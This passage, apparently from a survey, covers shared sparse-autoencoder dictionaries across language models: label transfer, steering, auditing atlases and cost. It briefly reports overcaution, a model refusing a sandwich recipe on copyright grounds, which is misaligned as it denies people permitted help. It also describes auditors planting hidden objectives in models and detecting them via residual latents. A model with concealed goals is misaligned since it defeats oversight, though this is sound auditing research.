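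Three other studies used models with more than 10 billion parameters, but none attached such a model to a finished sparse dictionary and measured how much of its activations the dictionary captured. Gorbett and Jana obtained usable text when they mapped between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B, but not when they mapped Qwen3 4B or Mistral-Nemo into Gemma 3 27B. Kim and Han transferred broad behavioural directions to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but included both models from the start.

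## Does a label written for one model hold in another?

Reconstruction scores can't show whether a label holds in another model, because they are calculated without the labels. Swapping the labels of two latents in a shared dictionary would not change its FVE or loss recovered. Qwen3.5-2B kept 97 per cent of its dedicated FVE when it joined SharedSAE, so the old latents can rebuild its activations. A separate test is needed to find out whether a latent labelled "legal terms" still fires on legal terms in that model.

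### Four scores for one label

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced four automated scores for labels. In one example, a latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "two wins under her belt", but is labelled "belt".

Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the latent. It is low here, because a language model asked for texts about belts will mostly write about leather and trousers, which don't activate the latent. Responsiveness measures whether the latent is more active on ordinary passages that contain the labelled concept than on those that don't. It is high, because the passages that activate the latent all contain the word "belt". Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations are all on the labelled concept. It is also high, because little else activates this latent. Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent's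 strength can make the model write about the labelled concept more often. Strengthening this latent might produce sentences about past achievements, which would not count as writing about belts.

Clarity matters most in the SharedSAE tests. Its formula is

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\,P(a_{\text{written}} > a_{\text{random}}) - 1\,\big|$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs in which a text written from the label activates the latent more than a random passage does. Suppose the language model writes 20 texts about belts. The latent fires on three of them and stays at zero on the other 17 and on every random passage. If ties count as half, $P$ is (3 + 8.5) / 20 = 0.575 and clarity is 0.15. In a simple case like this, clarity equals the share of written texts that activate the latent, so a score of 0.9 requires 18 of the 20.

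### Few labels pass, with or without sharing

Ognev and colleagues tested labels for 100 SharedSAE latents in each of the four original models. An unnamed language model wrote the labels from examples in one million text positions, and the team scored them on another 200,000. Shared labels came from the examples that ranked highest in the four models' joint vote, while per-model labels came from each model's own strongest examples.

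The team treated a label as reliable in a model if its clarity there was at least 0.9. The last three columns are averages over the labels that passed.

| | Passed | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE, shared label | 10.6% | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| SharedSAE, per-model labels | 21.7% | 0.629 | 0.438 | 0.217 |
| Dedicated SAEs (range over four) | 4.1–10.2% | 0.558–0.625 | 0.373–0.451 | 0.320–0.414 |

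A pass rate of 10.6 per cent is low, but dedicated SAEs do no better, so sharing is probably not the cause. Much of the problem seems to be how language models write labels. When the team took the clearest of each latent's four per-model labels, 30 per cent of latents had a label that passed in the model it came from. The single shared label passed in at least one model for only 17.2 per cent of latents. Some of that gain is luck, because four labels have more chances to pass than one. But the FADE experiments also suggest that the choice of labelling model matters. On one Gemma Scope dictionary, mean clarity was 0.39 with labels by Llama 3.2 1B and 0.61 with labels by GPT-4o.

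Better labelling will not give every latent a useful label. One latent in the sample received labels such as "word 'of' or 'is' or 'in'", and it may not represent a concept that anybody could describe clearly.

The pass rate for the whole dictionary could be even lower, because the sample underrepresents rare latents, which are harder to label. About 59 per cent of SharedSAE's latents fire on less than 0.1 per cent of tokens in every model, but only 20 of the 100 sampled latents are that rare.

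Faithfulness is the only score on which the shared labels look worse than all four dedicated SAEs. The team found no statistically significant difference, but if each dedicated SAE also had about 100 labels, only four to ten labels per SAE passed. A test on so few labels would detect only a very large difference.

### Moving a good label to the other models

For reuse, it matters more whether a label that works in one model also works in others. The 17.2 per cent of shared labels that passed in at least one model had a mean clarity of 0.85 across all four. That is encouraging, but it is based on about 17 labels, and the average includes the models in which they passed. The published figures imply that these labels passed in about 2.5 of the four models on average, and that their clarity averaged about 0.64 in the rest. In the simple case above, 0.64 would mean that roughly a third of the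 texts written from the label failed to activate the latent.

The clearest per-model labels scored slightly higher, with a mean clarity of 0.89 across the four models. It therefore seems worth writing several candidate labels and keeping the best one when many models will use it.

For each of 90 latents, Ognev and colleagues also obtained four labels, each written from one model's strongest examples without reference to the other models. The four labels named the same concept for 88 latents and partly agreed for the other two. Fifteen of the 90 latents represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse, so the agreement was not limited to single words. But the team had chosen most of the 90 partly because their values correlated well between models, so the result does not estimate agreement across the whole dictionary.

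Such labels agree partly because they come from much the same text. Of the 50 positions where a typical SharedSAE latent is strongest in one model, about 31 are also among the 50 strongest in another. For latents matched after training separate SAEs, the overlap was about 13. Kim and colleagues report a similar figure for the shared SAE on the Universal Activation Bus. Across 590 candidate latents, a median of 57 per cent of the inputs that appeared on at least one of two models' lists appeared on both. If the two lists are the same length, they share about 73 per cent of their entries.

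Labels also tended to get similar scores in different models. Between pairs of models, the scores had a correlation of 0.93 for clarity and 0.92 for both responsiveness and purity. These correlations don't show that the labels are right, because a vague label that scores 0.2 in all four models raises the correlation just as much as a good one that scores 0.95 in all four.

### Two models can use the same latent differently

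The correlation in faithfulness between models was only 0.37 for the shared labels and 0.46 for the clearest per-model labels. Evidently, a latent can respond to the same text in two models and still affect their outputs differently.

Suppose a latent labelled "questions about medicine doses" has the value 5 in both model A and model B. Each unit of the latent raises the score of "Sorry" as the next word by 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B, so the latent adds 4 to that score in A and 0.5 in B. A monitor that uses the latent to flag questions about doses works equally well on both models. But suppressing the latent to stop needless refusals will probably work in A and have almost no noticeable effect in B.

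In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two roles separately in Gemma 2. For each latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output matrix and listed the 20 tokens with the highest values. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more the model favours a token on the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience," when the latent is amplified.

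A label written from activating text can be accurate and still be a poor guide to steering, even in the model it was written for. Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

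Ognev and colleagues computed input and output scores for labelled SharedSAE latents. The mean correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores.

They also tested the effect on output directly by adding each of 280 latents to the activations in each model and listing the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, where 1 would be identical, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This probably understates the agreement, because it compares spellings. A latent for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3, which counts as no overlap. Other disagreements were real. For example, latents for word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

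### Steering with shared latents

The best evidence that shared latents can still be useful for control is a steering test with 12 labelled latents, ten for broader concepts and two for particular words. Ognev and colleagues added each latent at every position while each model continued 16 prompts. They repeated this at several strengths, set as multiples of the latent's typical strong activation. A panel of language models, given no indication of which texts had been steered, judged whether the concept appeared and rated coherence from 1 to 5.

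At steering strength 1, the share of texts that contained the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and coherence barely fell. At strength 2 the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence dropped from around 4 to about 2.5. At strength 4 the share rose by roughly 50 points, and the text stopped being fluent. Steering with random latents at the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points. Qwen3, Llama and OLMo responded almost identically to each strength, so a setting tuned on one of them would be a reasonable starting point for the other two. The coherence ratings exclude Gemma, whose text the judges rated 1.0 to 1.8 even without steering.

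Success depended on the kind of latent. At strength 2, latents for rock layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and the years in citations never worked at any strength, although some of these are probably among the easiest to label.

In Atlas-Alignment, Puri and colleagues also checked steering by running the steered text through Gemma and measuring the activations of the atlas latents used for the query. These activations rose by 0.84 to 3.91 on average, compared with at most 0.09 for random directions. But a query can combine several latents, so the result does not show that any single label is enough.

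Users can improve their chances of steering successfully by testing how a latent affects the model's output before choosing it. Arad and colleagues excluded latents with an output score below 0.1 and repeated a standard steering benchmark on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking latents only by how their activations correlate with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering. With a shared dictionary, the output score has to be measured on the model being steered, because a correlation of 0.48 is too low to rely on a score from another model.

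### How much of the agreement comes from training?

SharedSAE's training rewards two models for selecting a latent on the same passages. When they do, the labeller reads the same passages for both models, so some of the agreement in a test of labels comes from training. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for a shared dictionary, which are whether the models choose the same latents and whether the values correlate. It does not directly optimise the third, shared meaning.

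They offer several tests that avoid part of the problem. In one, they removed the TopK selection and compared the encoders' raw outputs. For latents that all four models use, they took the 50 positions where one model responds most strongly, and the best of the other three models typically responded at all 50. Of 66 latents that had seemed specific to one model, 41 were shared. They also found rare latents whose strongest positions corresponded to the same words under four different tokenizers. In another comparison, the arrangement of decoder directions had an SVCCA similarity of 0.34 between models, against 0.17 when the latents were shuffled. This evidence is weaker, but it does not involve TopK.

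None of these tests is fully independent, because they examine encoders and decoders that were shaped by training. Ognev and colleagues give the most weight to results from models attached later, since the frozen latents cannot change to fit a new model. But the new model's encoder still learns from the original models' selections. They leave a measure that uses no part of the shared system to future work.

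Even if training produced the agreement between models, labels can still be reused as long as that agreement holds on new text. But it would then be much weaker evidence that the models shared these concepts beforehand. Consistent with the objection, agreement is weakest on a latent's effect on output, which training does not target directly.

### Labels that work only on some text

A label can be consistent across all models and still be too broad. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested public labels for SAEs on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than wording. At layer 53, these latents failed to fire on 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases and 30.1 per cent of Serbian translations. For instance,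 a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on a sentence about a Polish skier when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic.

The measured gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound, because Karne chose latents that already worked in English and Russian. This selection does not inflate the gap between the two Serbian alphabets. For the same sentences, the miss rate was 25.6 per cent in Latin script and 34.6 per cent in Cyrillic, even though one script can be converted to the other letter by letter.

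The miss rates follow how common each language and script probably is in training data. If that is why the misses occur, the same label could miss different texts in a new model trained on a different mix of languages. The SharedSAE label tests would not detect this because they use only English.

### What to check in a new model

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) treats automatic labels as hypotheses. Older models compute the latent values in this system, so a latent that fires on a prompt is not by itself evidence about the new model. Wu and Che also require at least one of three things: the new model's decoder gives the latent substantial weight, the latent matches the behaviour under study, or changing the latent changes the output.

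Users of a shared dictionary can limit their checks to the labels that matter for their task. What to check depends on how they will use each label.

| Purpose | Question for the new model | Where the sample comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false alarms | Does the passage contain the concept? | Passages on which the latent fires |
| Avoiding misses | Does the latent fire? | Passages that contain the concept, found without using the latent |
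| Steering | Does the concept appear in readable text? | New prompts, at several strengths |

People easily forget to check for misses, which are passages where the label applies but the latent doesn't activate. Reading the latent's strongest examples can't reveal misses, because those examples only include passages where it did activate. The sample should also include the languages and chat markers that will appear when the model is used.

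To estimate how many labels fail in a new model, a user can test a random sample. Suppose 12 out of 100 labels fail. The standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} = 0.032$$

and the 95 per cent interval is about two standard errors either way, or 6 to 18 per cent. With 48 failures in 400 labels, the interval would shrink to 9 to 15 per cent. A hundred labels are therefore enough to tell a mostly sound dictionary from a bad one. Comparing two models takes more, because a difference of five points would be lost in the noise with 100 labels each.

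A particular label may fail even if few labels do overall. For an important monitor, the user should therefore test its latent on a sample of passages rather than check a sample of labels. If the latent fires on all 59 passages that contain the concept, its miss rate is probably below 5 per cent, because a latent that misses 5 per cent would fire on all 59 with a probability of only $0.95^{59} = 0.048$.

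### How one wrong label reaches every model

Suppose ten models each have a monitor based on the same concept, and any label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. On average, one monitor fails whether or not the models share a dictionary. But sharing one label raises the chance that all ten fail together from one in ten billion, with independent labels, to one in ten.

Labels for dedicated SAEs are not fully independent either, because the same few language models write most of them. Karne found almost the same pattern of misses with labels from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Ten separate dictionaries would still give some protection, because SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different latents.

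Comparing models does not reveal an error in the original label, because every model uses the same label. If ten models share a latent labelled "deception" that actually fires on any mention of secrets, it will do so in all ten. An auditor may then take the ten matching results as strong confirmation, although they all depend on one label that somebody checked at most once.

Comparing the labels written for each model makes it easier to catch errors that arise in only one of them. One SharedSAE latent has the shared label "marijuana or drug-related terms", and the labels written from Qwen3, Llama and Gemma are similar. The label written from OLMo's examples is "food or drug-related terms". If the OLMo label is right, a drug monitor that uses this latent on OLMo would also flag recipes.

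Correcting a shared label once corrects it for every model that uses the dictionary. This does not update earlier analyses, so the maintainers need to record which version of a label each analysis used.

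## What does a shared dictionary miss in a new model?

A shared dictionary may have no latent for something a new model does. Checking the labels of existing latents can't reveal this gap, though it can reveal that an old latent has the wrong description for the new model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no change to an SAE's latents can affect the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

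A missing latent can also mislead the user. Suppose a new model represents calls to an external tool with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the nearest latent in the dictionary has the direction (1, 0) and the label "source code". When the model represents a call strongly, with the activation (6, 8), the latent fires with a value of 6 and the reconstruction is (6, 0). The user sees only "source code", although the reconstruction leaves out 64 per cent of the activation's squared length. This is a serious problem for auditors, who often audit a model because of what is new in it.

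### Reading a new model through four older ones

Wu and Che designed their reference atlases for such audits. They used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families. Each atlas has four founding models, and the fifth model is treated as a new release. Atlas A leaves out Mistral and Atlas B leaves out Qwen. Both have 65,536 latents and cover the residual stream 60 per cent of the way through each model.

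One encoder $E$ reads the activations of all four panel models and produces a single sparse code $z$. To attach a new model, Wu and Che fit only a linear decoder $D_{\text{new}}$ from that code to the new model's activations:

$$z = E(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{new}}\,z$$

The code $z$ is computed without the new model's activations, so for a given text it is the same whichever model the user attaches. The atlas therefore shows what the new model shares with the panel, measured by how much of the new model's activity the panel's features can predict. The user also has to run the whole panel on every input. For Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, that means running four other models with about 31 billion parameters in total.

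The shared part can still help control a new model. Wu and Che picked ten atlas latents linked to refusal and added their directions to the new models' activations. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 28 to 58 per cent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### How much stays unexplained

The table shows the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the increase in next-word loss when the atlas reconstruction replaces the real activation.

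| Model | FVU, in the panel | FVU, left out | Loss increase, in the panel | Loss increase, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31–0.32 | – | 0.10–0.15 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.41 | – | 0.02–0.04 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.38 | – | 0.07–0.09 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Being left out of the panel affects Qwen much more than Mistral. When Qwen was left out, the divergence between its normal next-word predictions and those made with the reconstruction was 1.25, about seven times the 0.18 it had as a panel member. Mistral's divergence when left out was 0.43, similar to OLMo's as a panel member.

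Wu and Che read the increase for Qwen as a measure of how much of the model lies outside the panel's coverage. They argue that the atlas design can fit Qwen because it did when Qwen was in the panel. But when Qwen is left out, the latents are no longer trained on its activations and the encoder no longer receives them. Some of the missing variation could therefore come from features that the panel also has but that Qwen uses at different moments.

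Experiments by Ognev and colleagues suggest that this effect can be large. Giving Gemma 3 1B its own encoder as well as a decoder cut the unexplained variation from about 34 to 19 per cent, so the old latents could account for nearly half of what the decoder alone missed. But the better score could mislead an auditor, because an encoder and decoder trained on the new model might fit some of its new behaviour into old latents, where it would appear under old labels.

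Unusually large activations may also contribute to Qwen's result. Wu and Che found that these were the hardest to reconstruct, notably in Qwen, and an atlas that reconstructs them poorly could disrupt the predictions even if it missed no concept. The absolute values also need some caution, because in a later test a decoder for modified versions of Mistral left only 0.117 unexplained on neutral text, and the paper does not explain why this is so far below 0.59.

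### A second dictionary for the remainder

Wu and Che then train another SAE on whatever the atlas fails to reconstruct:

$$r = x_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{new}}\,z$$

Suppose the decoder uses the panel's code for a sentence about desserts to predict the activation (3, 0), and Mistral's real activation is (3, 0.2). Somebody then secretly trains Mistral to advertise a dessert brand, and its activation on the same sentence becomes (3, 4). The panel's code for the sentence hasn't changed, so the prediction is still (3, 0). The remainder grows from (0, 0.2) to (0, 4), and the second dictionary can learn a latent for it.

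On ordinary web text, this residual dictionary used 2,939 latents for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, none of which inherits a label. Writing the labels by hand would take about 245 hours for Mistral and 560 for Qwen, at the five minutes per label assumed earlier. Writing and scoring them with Llama 70B would cost roughly $40 for Mistral and $90 for Qwen. Testing would probably be more expensive, since Wu and Che want every important label checked with new examples, altered prompts and interventions.

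Residual latents also have to be labelled and analysed again for each model, because the numbering of Mistral's doesn't correspond to the numbering of Qwen's. A shared dictionary saves the most work on what the models have in common, but auditors may need that information least.

If the new model shares a bias with all four panel models, the atlas can reconstruct it, so the residual dictionary will not flag it. The bias may still show up among the atlas latents, but only if their labels describe it.

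### Tests with planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the method against a known answer by training three hidden objectives into both Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each case, they trained a small residual dictionary on transcripts that showed the behaviour and matched transcripts that did not. They then ranked the latents by how much more active each was on the transcripts that showed the behaviour.

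A latent for the planted objective ranked first for both models with all three random seeds. For comparison, the team trained a dedicated SAE for Mistral and a crosscoder that pairs Mistral with Llama. The best relevant latent ranked 12th on average with the dedicated SAE and 9th with the crosscoder. The team did not train these alternatives for Qwen, so their performance on it is unknown.

Wu and Che count both alternatives as failures, but an auditor who read the top 20 labels from either one would usually have found the objective. The training text may also have favoured the residual dictionary, which was trained directly on the transcripts. For the dessert objective, these supplied about 17,000 token positions. The alternatives were each trained on 400 million tokens, most of which must have come from other text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would have shown how much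 the atlas itself contributes.

The test was also easier than a real search for a hidden objective, because the modified models showed the planted behaviour on every audit prompt. Anyone who read the transcripts would have noticed, for example, that a model kept recommending the same mousse. The experiment shows that the method can locate the directions behind a behaviour the auditor can already elicit, but not that it would uncover a behaviour nobody has seen.

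The directions did control the planted behaviour, which fell from 100 per cent of responses to zero when the team subtracted the top six at every step of generation. Wu and Che call this a diagnostic tool, not a finished remedy, because it can make answers generic.

### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also looked for differences that nobody had planted. They used the residual dictionaries trained on web text to compare 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones about institutions. In both models, the atlas latents covered shared subjects such as protests, elections and media regulation. Qwen's residual latents added a group about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Mistral had a comparable group with a different emphasis, including denying protest permits in the name of public order.

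The team then suppressed Qwen's group while the model answered two sets of 20 political prompts, 50 times each. Refusals fell from 100 to 64 per cent on one set, and answers with a law-and-order framing fell from 100 to 42 per cent on the other. Answers to 100 prompts on mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed.

The four panel models all had Western developers, and a panel with models closer to Qwen might have absorbed the same framing into its shared latents. Wu and Che therefore describe the result as a fact about Qwen relative to this panel and these prompts, not as a judgement of Qwen itself. They found no political prompts in their set on which Qwen started out neutral, and they scored the answers with an automatic rubric, without human raters. They also withheld the prompts, partly for the safety of collaborators, which makes the result hard to repeat.

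The control prompts show that Qwen could still do unrelated tasks, but they don't show whether the intervention changed only this framing or political writing in general.

### Comparing two model families directly

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a different method and found similar content in a newer Qwen model. Their crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B reserves 5 per cent of its latents for each model. One of Qwen's reserved latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer where it normally refused. Llama's reserved latents included one for American exceptionalism. Each of these two latents had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

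The two studies' agreement gives some support to both, but neither team came to the subject of politics by chance. Wu and Che ranked latents by their response to politics, and Jiralerspong and Bricken expected ideological differences from earlier work. A better example of an unexpected discovery is a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

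The team checked whether a latent was exclusive to one model by mapping its direction into the other model with a linear stitch, steering both models and asking Claude Opus 4.1 how similar the results were. All the latents above got the highest score for exclusivity. But linear stitches often lose rare directions, as Chen and colleagues found with steering vectors for Czech, so a high score could also come from a poor mapping.

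Even a correct result applies only to the representation. Llama may have learned the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's.

Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates and then testing each one. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four, while latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan appeared less reliably.

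The boundary between shared and exclusive features is not always clear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. The crosscoder had more features exclusive to the standard model, but its latents did not fall into distinct shared and exclusive groups, so the count depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

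A crosscoder of this kind covers one pair of models. For each pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end graphics processors to collect activations, another day on one processor to train a crosscoder, and about 500,000 Claude queries for the analysis. SharedSAE covers more models but is poorly suited to finding differences between them. When Ognev and colleagues checked the raw encoder outputs, they found that only 24 of its 32,768 latents responded in just one model, which was Gemma for 21 of them. This low number does not show that the models have few features of their own, because SharedSAE's training rewards latents that help reconstruct every model.

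### Other layers

SharedSAE, the reference atlas and the Universal Activation Bus each cover a single depth. The main SharedSAE dictionary sits about 85 per cent of the way through each model. Ognev and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the experiment at half depth, where the shared dictionary kept about 94 per cent of the dedicated SAEs' FVE, the same as at the later layer. The method evidently works at more than one depth, but each depth has its own latents, which need their own labels. Following a computation through all 28 layers of Qwen3 1.7B would require 28 shared dictionaries.

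### Languages and subjects

A dictionary can also miss things that the founding models know well if its training text rarely mentions them. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this for two SAEs, one they trained on Qwen2.5 7B with educational web text and a public one on Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze each SAE and trained a small extra SAE, with 1,024 latents, on what the frozen one missed in a given subject or language. The table shows the FVE.

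| Text | Qwen, SAE alone | Qwen, with extra latents | Llama, SAE alone | Llama, with extra latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671–0.676 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |

On Russian text, the Qwen SAE explained less than half of the variation, while the Llama SAE did almost as well as on general text, so the gap depends on the dictionary and model as well as the language. Users can look for such gaps before reading any labels by measuring FVE separately on each kind of text they care about.

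The extra latents closed much of the gap and barely affected general text. Continuing to train the whole Qwen SAE on United Nations debates gave a higher FVE on the debates (0.850), but its FVE on general text fell to 0.515. Adding latents to the frozen SAE also requires only 1,024 new labels. One could probably train such an extension for all the models in a shared dictionary at once, but Koriagin and colleagues tested only one model at a time.

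*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in whether their Wikipedia training text is English or multilingual. The multilingual SAEs were better for making Gemma 2 9B answer in a chosen language, but the gains for Llama 3.1 8B were smaller and less consistent. Training language matters for Atlas-Alignment because its Concept Atlas is a Gemma Scope SAE, a type that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes as trained mainly on English. Even a multilingual model aligned to such an atlas gets a list of concepts centred on English.

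In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) question whether general-purpose SAEs are the right goal. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. What Gemma Scope missed was also easier to predict from the activation with a linear map, which suggests it contained features the SAE could have learned. The comparison somewhat favours the medical SAEs, because their training text had the same question format as the data they were built for.

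Even a very large dictionary can have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A shared dictionary has to be broad to serve many models and users, so it will tend to be weak on specialist subjects unless someone adds latents for them.

### Abilities the founding models lacked

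More text cannot help if none of the founding models has the relevant ability. Chat-tuning and later stages of training can add features for new abilities. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces the tool use a model learned through reinforcement learning to one latent in a crosscoder that compares the model with its earlier version. As with chat-tuning, the latent could instead reflect an old feature that the model now uses differently.

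The existing shared dictionaries are poorly suited to new abilities. The five models in the atlas experiments all date from 2024, and SharedSAE's founders are base models with one to two billion parameters, so neither dictionary had much chance to learn latents for long chains of reasoning or extended tool use.

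## When does reuse cost less than a dictionary for each model?

A labelled dictionary can cost from a few dollars to more than $100,000, depending on its size and on who checks the labels. The number of models needed to justify sharing one varies just as widely, and depends mostly on how much of the original work people have to repeat for each new model.

### The break-even number

Let $T$ be the cost of collecting activations and training one SAE, $L$ the cost of writing its labels, and $V$ the cost of checking them. Dedicated dictionaries for $n$ models then cost

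$$C_{\text{dedicated}} = n\,(T + L + V)$$

With reuse, somebody first pays a one-time cost $F$ to train, label and check the shared dictionary. Each new model then costs $A$ to attach. People also re-check a share $r$ of the labels, and they may spend $E$ on a small extra dictionary for whatever the shared one misses:

$$C_{\text{reuse}} = F + n\,(A + rV + E)$$

The two totals are equal at

$$n^* = \frac{F}{(T - A) + L + (1-r)\,V - E}$$

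The denominator is the saving on each model. If it is zero or negative, reuse never costs less, however many models share the dictionary. For someone who uses a free public dictionary such as Gemma Scope, $F = 0$, so reuse costs less from the first model whenever the saving is positive.

Dictionaries also go out of date. If the maintainers have to build a new one after every $m$ models, the average cost per model is $F/m + A + rV + E$. This is lower than the cost of a dedicated dictionary only if $m$ is greater than the break-even number $n^*$. That number counts only models added after the founding models, so a user who also needs the founding models breaks even sooner.

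### One layer of a few small models

Ognev and colleagues report about four hours for the joint run on their four models, but the whole run probably took about 11 hours. Each pass over the text took 11 minutes, so four hours covers only 22 of the 62 passes, and the surviving log starts at pass 41.

The paper gives no training time for a dedicated SAE, but a range can be estimated from its other figures. Attaching a model to a three-model dictionary took 45 to 49 minutes for eight passes, or about 6 minutes a pass. A dedicated SAE has an encoder and decoder of the same size and doesn't need the original models' selections, so a pass should take no more than 6 minutes. The low estimate comes from joint training, where a pass runs encoders and decoders 20 times per training step. A dedicated pass runs them twice, which suggests about 1.1 minutes a pass. Eight passes would then take 9 to 47 minutes,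 and the 64 passes of a fully trained SAE would take between 70 minutes and a little over 6 hours.

Attaching a model saves no computation compared with training a dedicated SAE for the same number of passes. It also takes longer when the dictionary has more founding models. Attaching Qwen3.5-2B to a dictionary with four founding models took 67 minutes.

At an assumed $2 per hour for the graphics processor, the joint run costs about $23, and an attachment or a short dedicated run costs about $2. Labels for 32,768 latents cost about $421 at the Llama 70B prices given earlier, including $414 for checking them. The one-time cost $F$, which covers the joint run and the labels, is therefore about $444.

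The residual dictionaries that Wu and Che trained, which had 4.5 and 10 per cent as many active latents as the atlas has in total, are a rough guide to the size of the extra dictionary. The table assumes 10 per cent, ignores the small cost of training the extra dictionary, and treats attachment and dedicated training as equally expensive. The last column uses the assumed times and wage for human labelling.

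| Labels re-checked in each model | Saving per model, automated labels | Models to break even | Saving per model, human labels | Models to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $337 | 2 | $113,000 | 2 |
| 50% | $172 | 3 | $93,400 | 2 |
| 80% | $47 | 10 | $78,600 | 2 |
| 100% | −$36 | never | $68,800 | 2 |

With automated labels, reuse stops saving work when people re-check about 91 per cent of the labels. Writing these labels takes so little work that reuse saves a meaningful amount only by avoiding checks. With human labels, reuse saves work from the second model onward even if people re-check every label, because most of the work is reading examples and writing descriptions.

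The automated column may still overstate the savings from reuse, because it compares a fully checked dedicated dictionary with a partly checked shared one. If the owner of the dedicated dictionary also checked only a random sample of 400 labels, for about $5, checking would cost the same either way, and reuse would save little more than the $7 for writing the labels.

Staff time could easily matter more than any of these sums. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, 11 extra hours spent matching tokenizers and fixing the attachment code would use up the $337. But the table leaves out the analyses that people build on particular latents, and repeating one week of that work would cost $1,200. For a small dictionary, avoiding that repetition is probably the better reason to keep the old numbering, though any analysis that depends on how a latent affects the output needs a new test anyway.

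### Every layer of a larger model

Public SAE suites cover many layers and use far more text. A suite for a 9-billion-parameter model with 42 layers might have one SAE per layer, each with 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues reported, training each SAE takes 24 hours on eight TPUv3 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs $384 per SAE, or about $16,100 for all 42.

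Running the model once over the text takes roughly as much arithmetic as training three of these SAEs, which adds about $1,200. This assumes all layers train at the same time, so nobody has to store the activations. Writing and checking 5.5 million labels costs another $70,700. One dedicated suite, much smaller than Gemma Scope, therefore costs about $88,000, four fifths of it for labelling.

Four dedicated suites would cost $352,000. A joint suite for four such models would cost about $237,000 if joint training takes 2.5 times the computation of four separate runs, an estimate based on the number of encoder and decoder passes. That price includes checking the labels in only one of the models. If people re-checked more than about 55 per cent of the labels in each of the other three, the joint suite would cost more than the dedicated ones.

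For later models, the result depends on how much text an attachment needs. Ognev and colleagues gave attached models the same text as dedicated SAEs. Nobody has tested whether a tenth of the text would be enough at this scale, but the difference is worth knowing:

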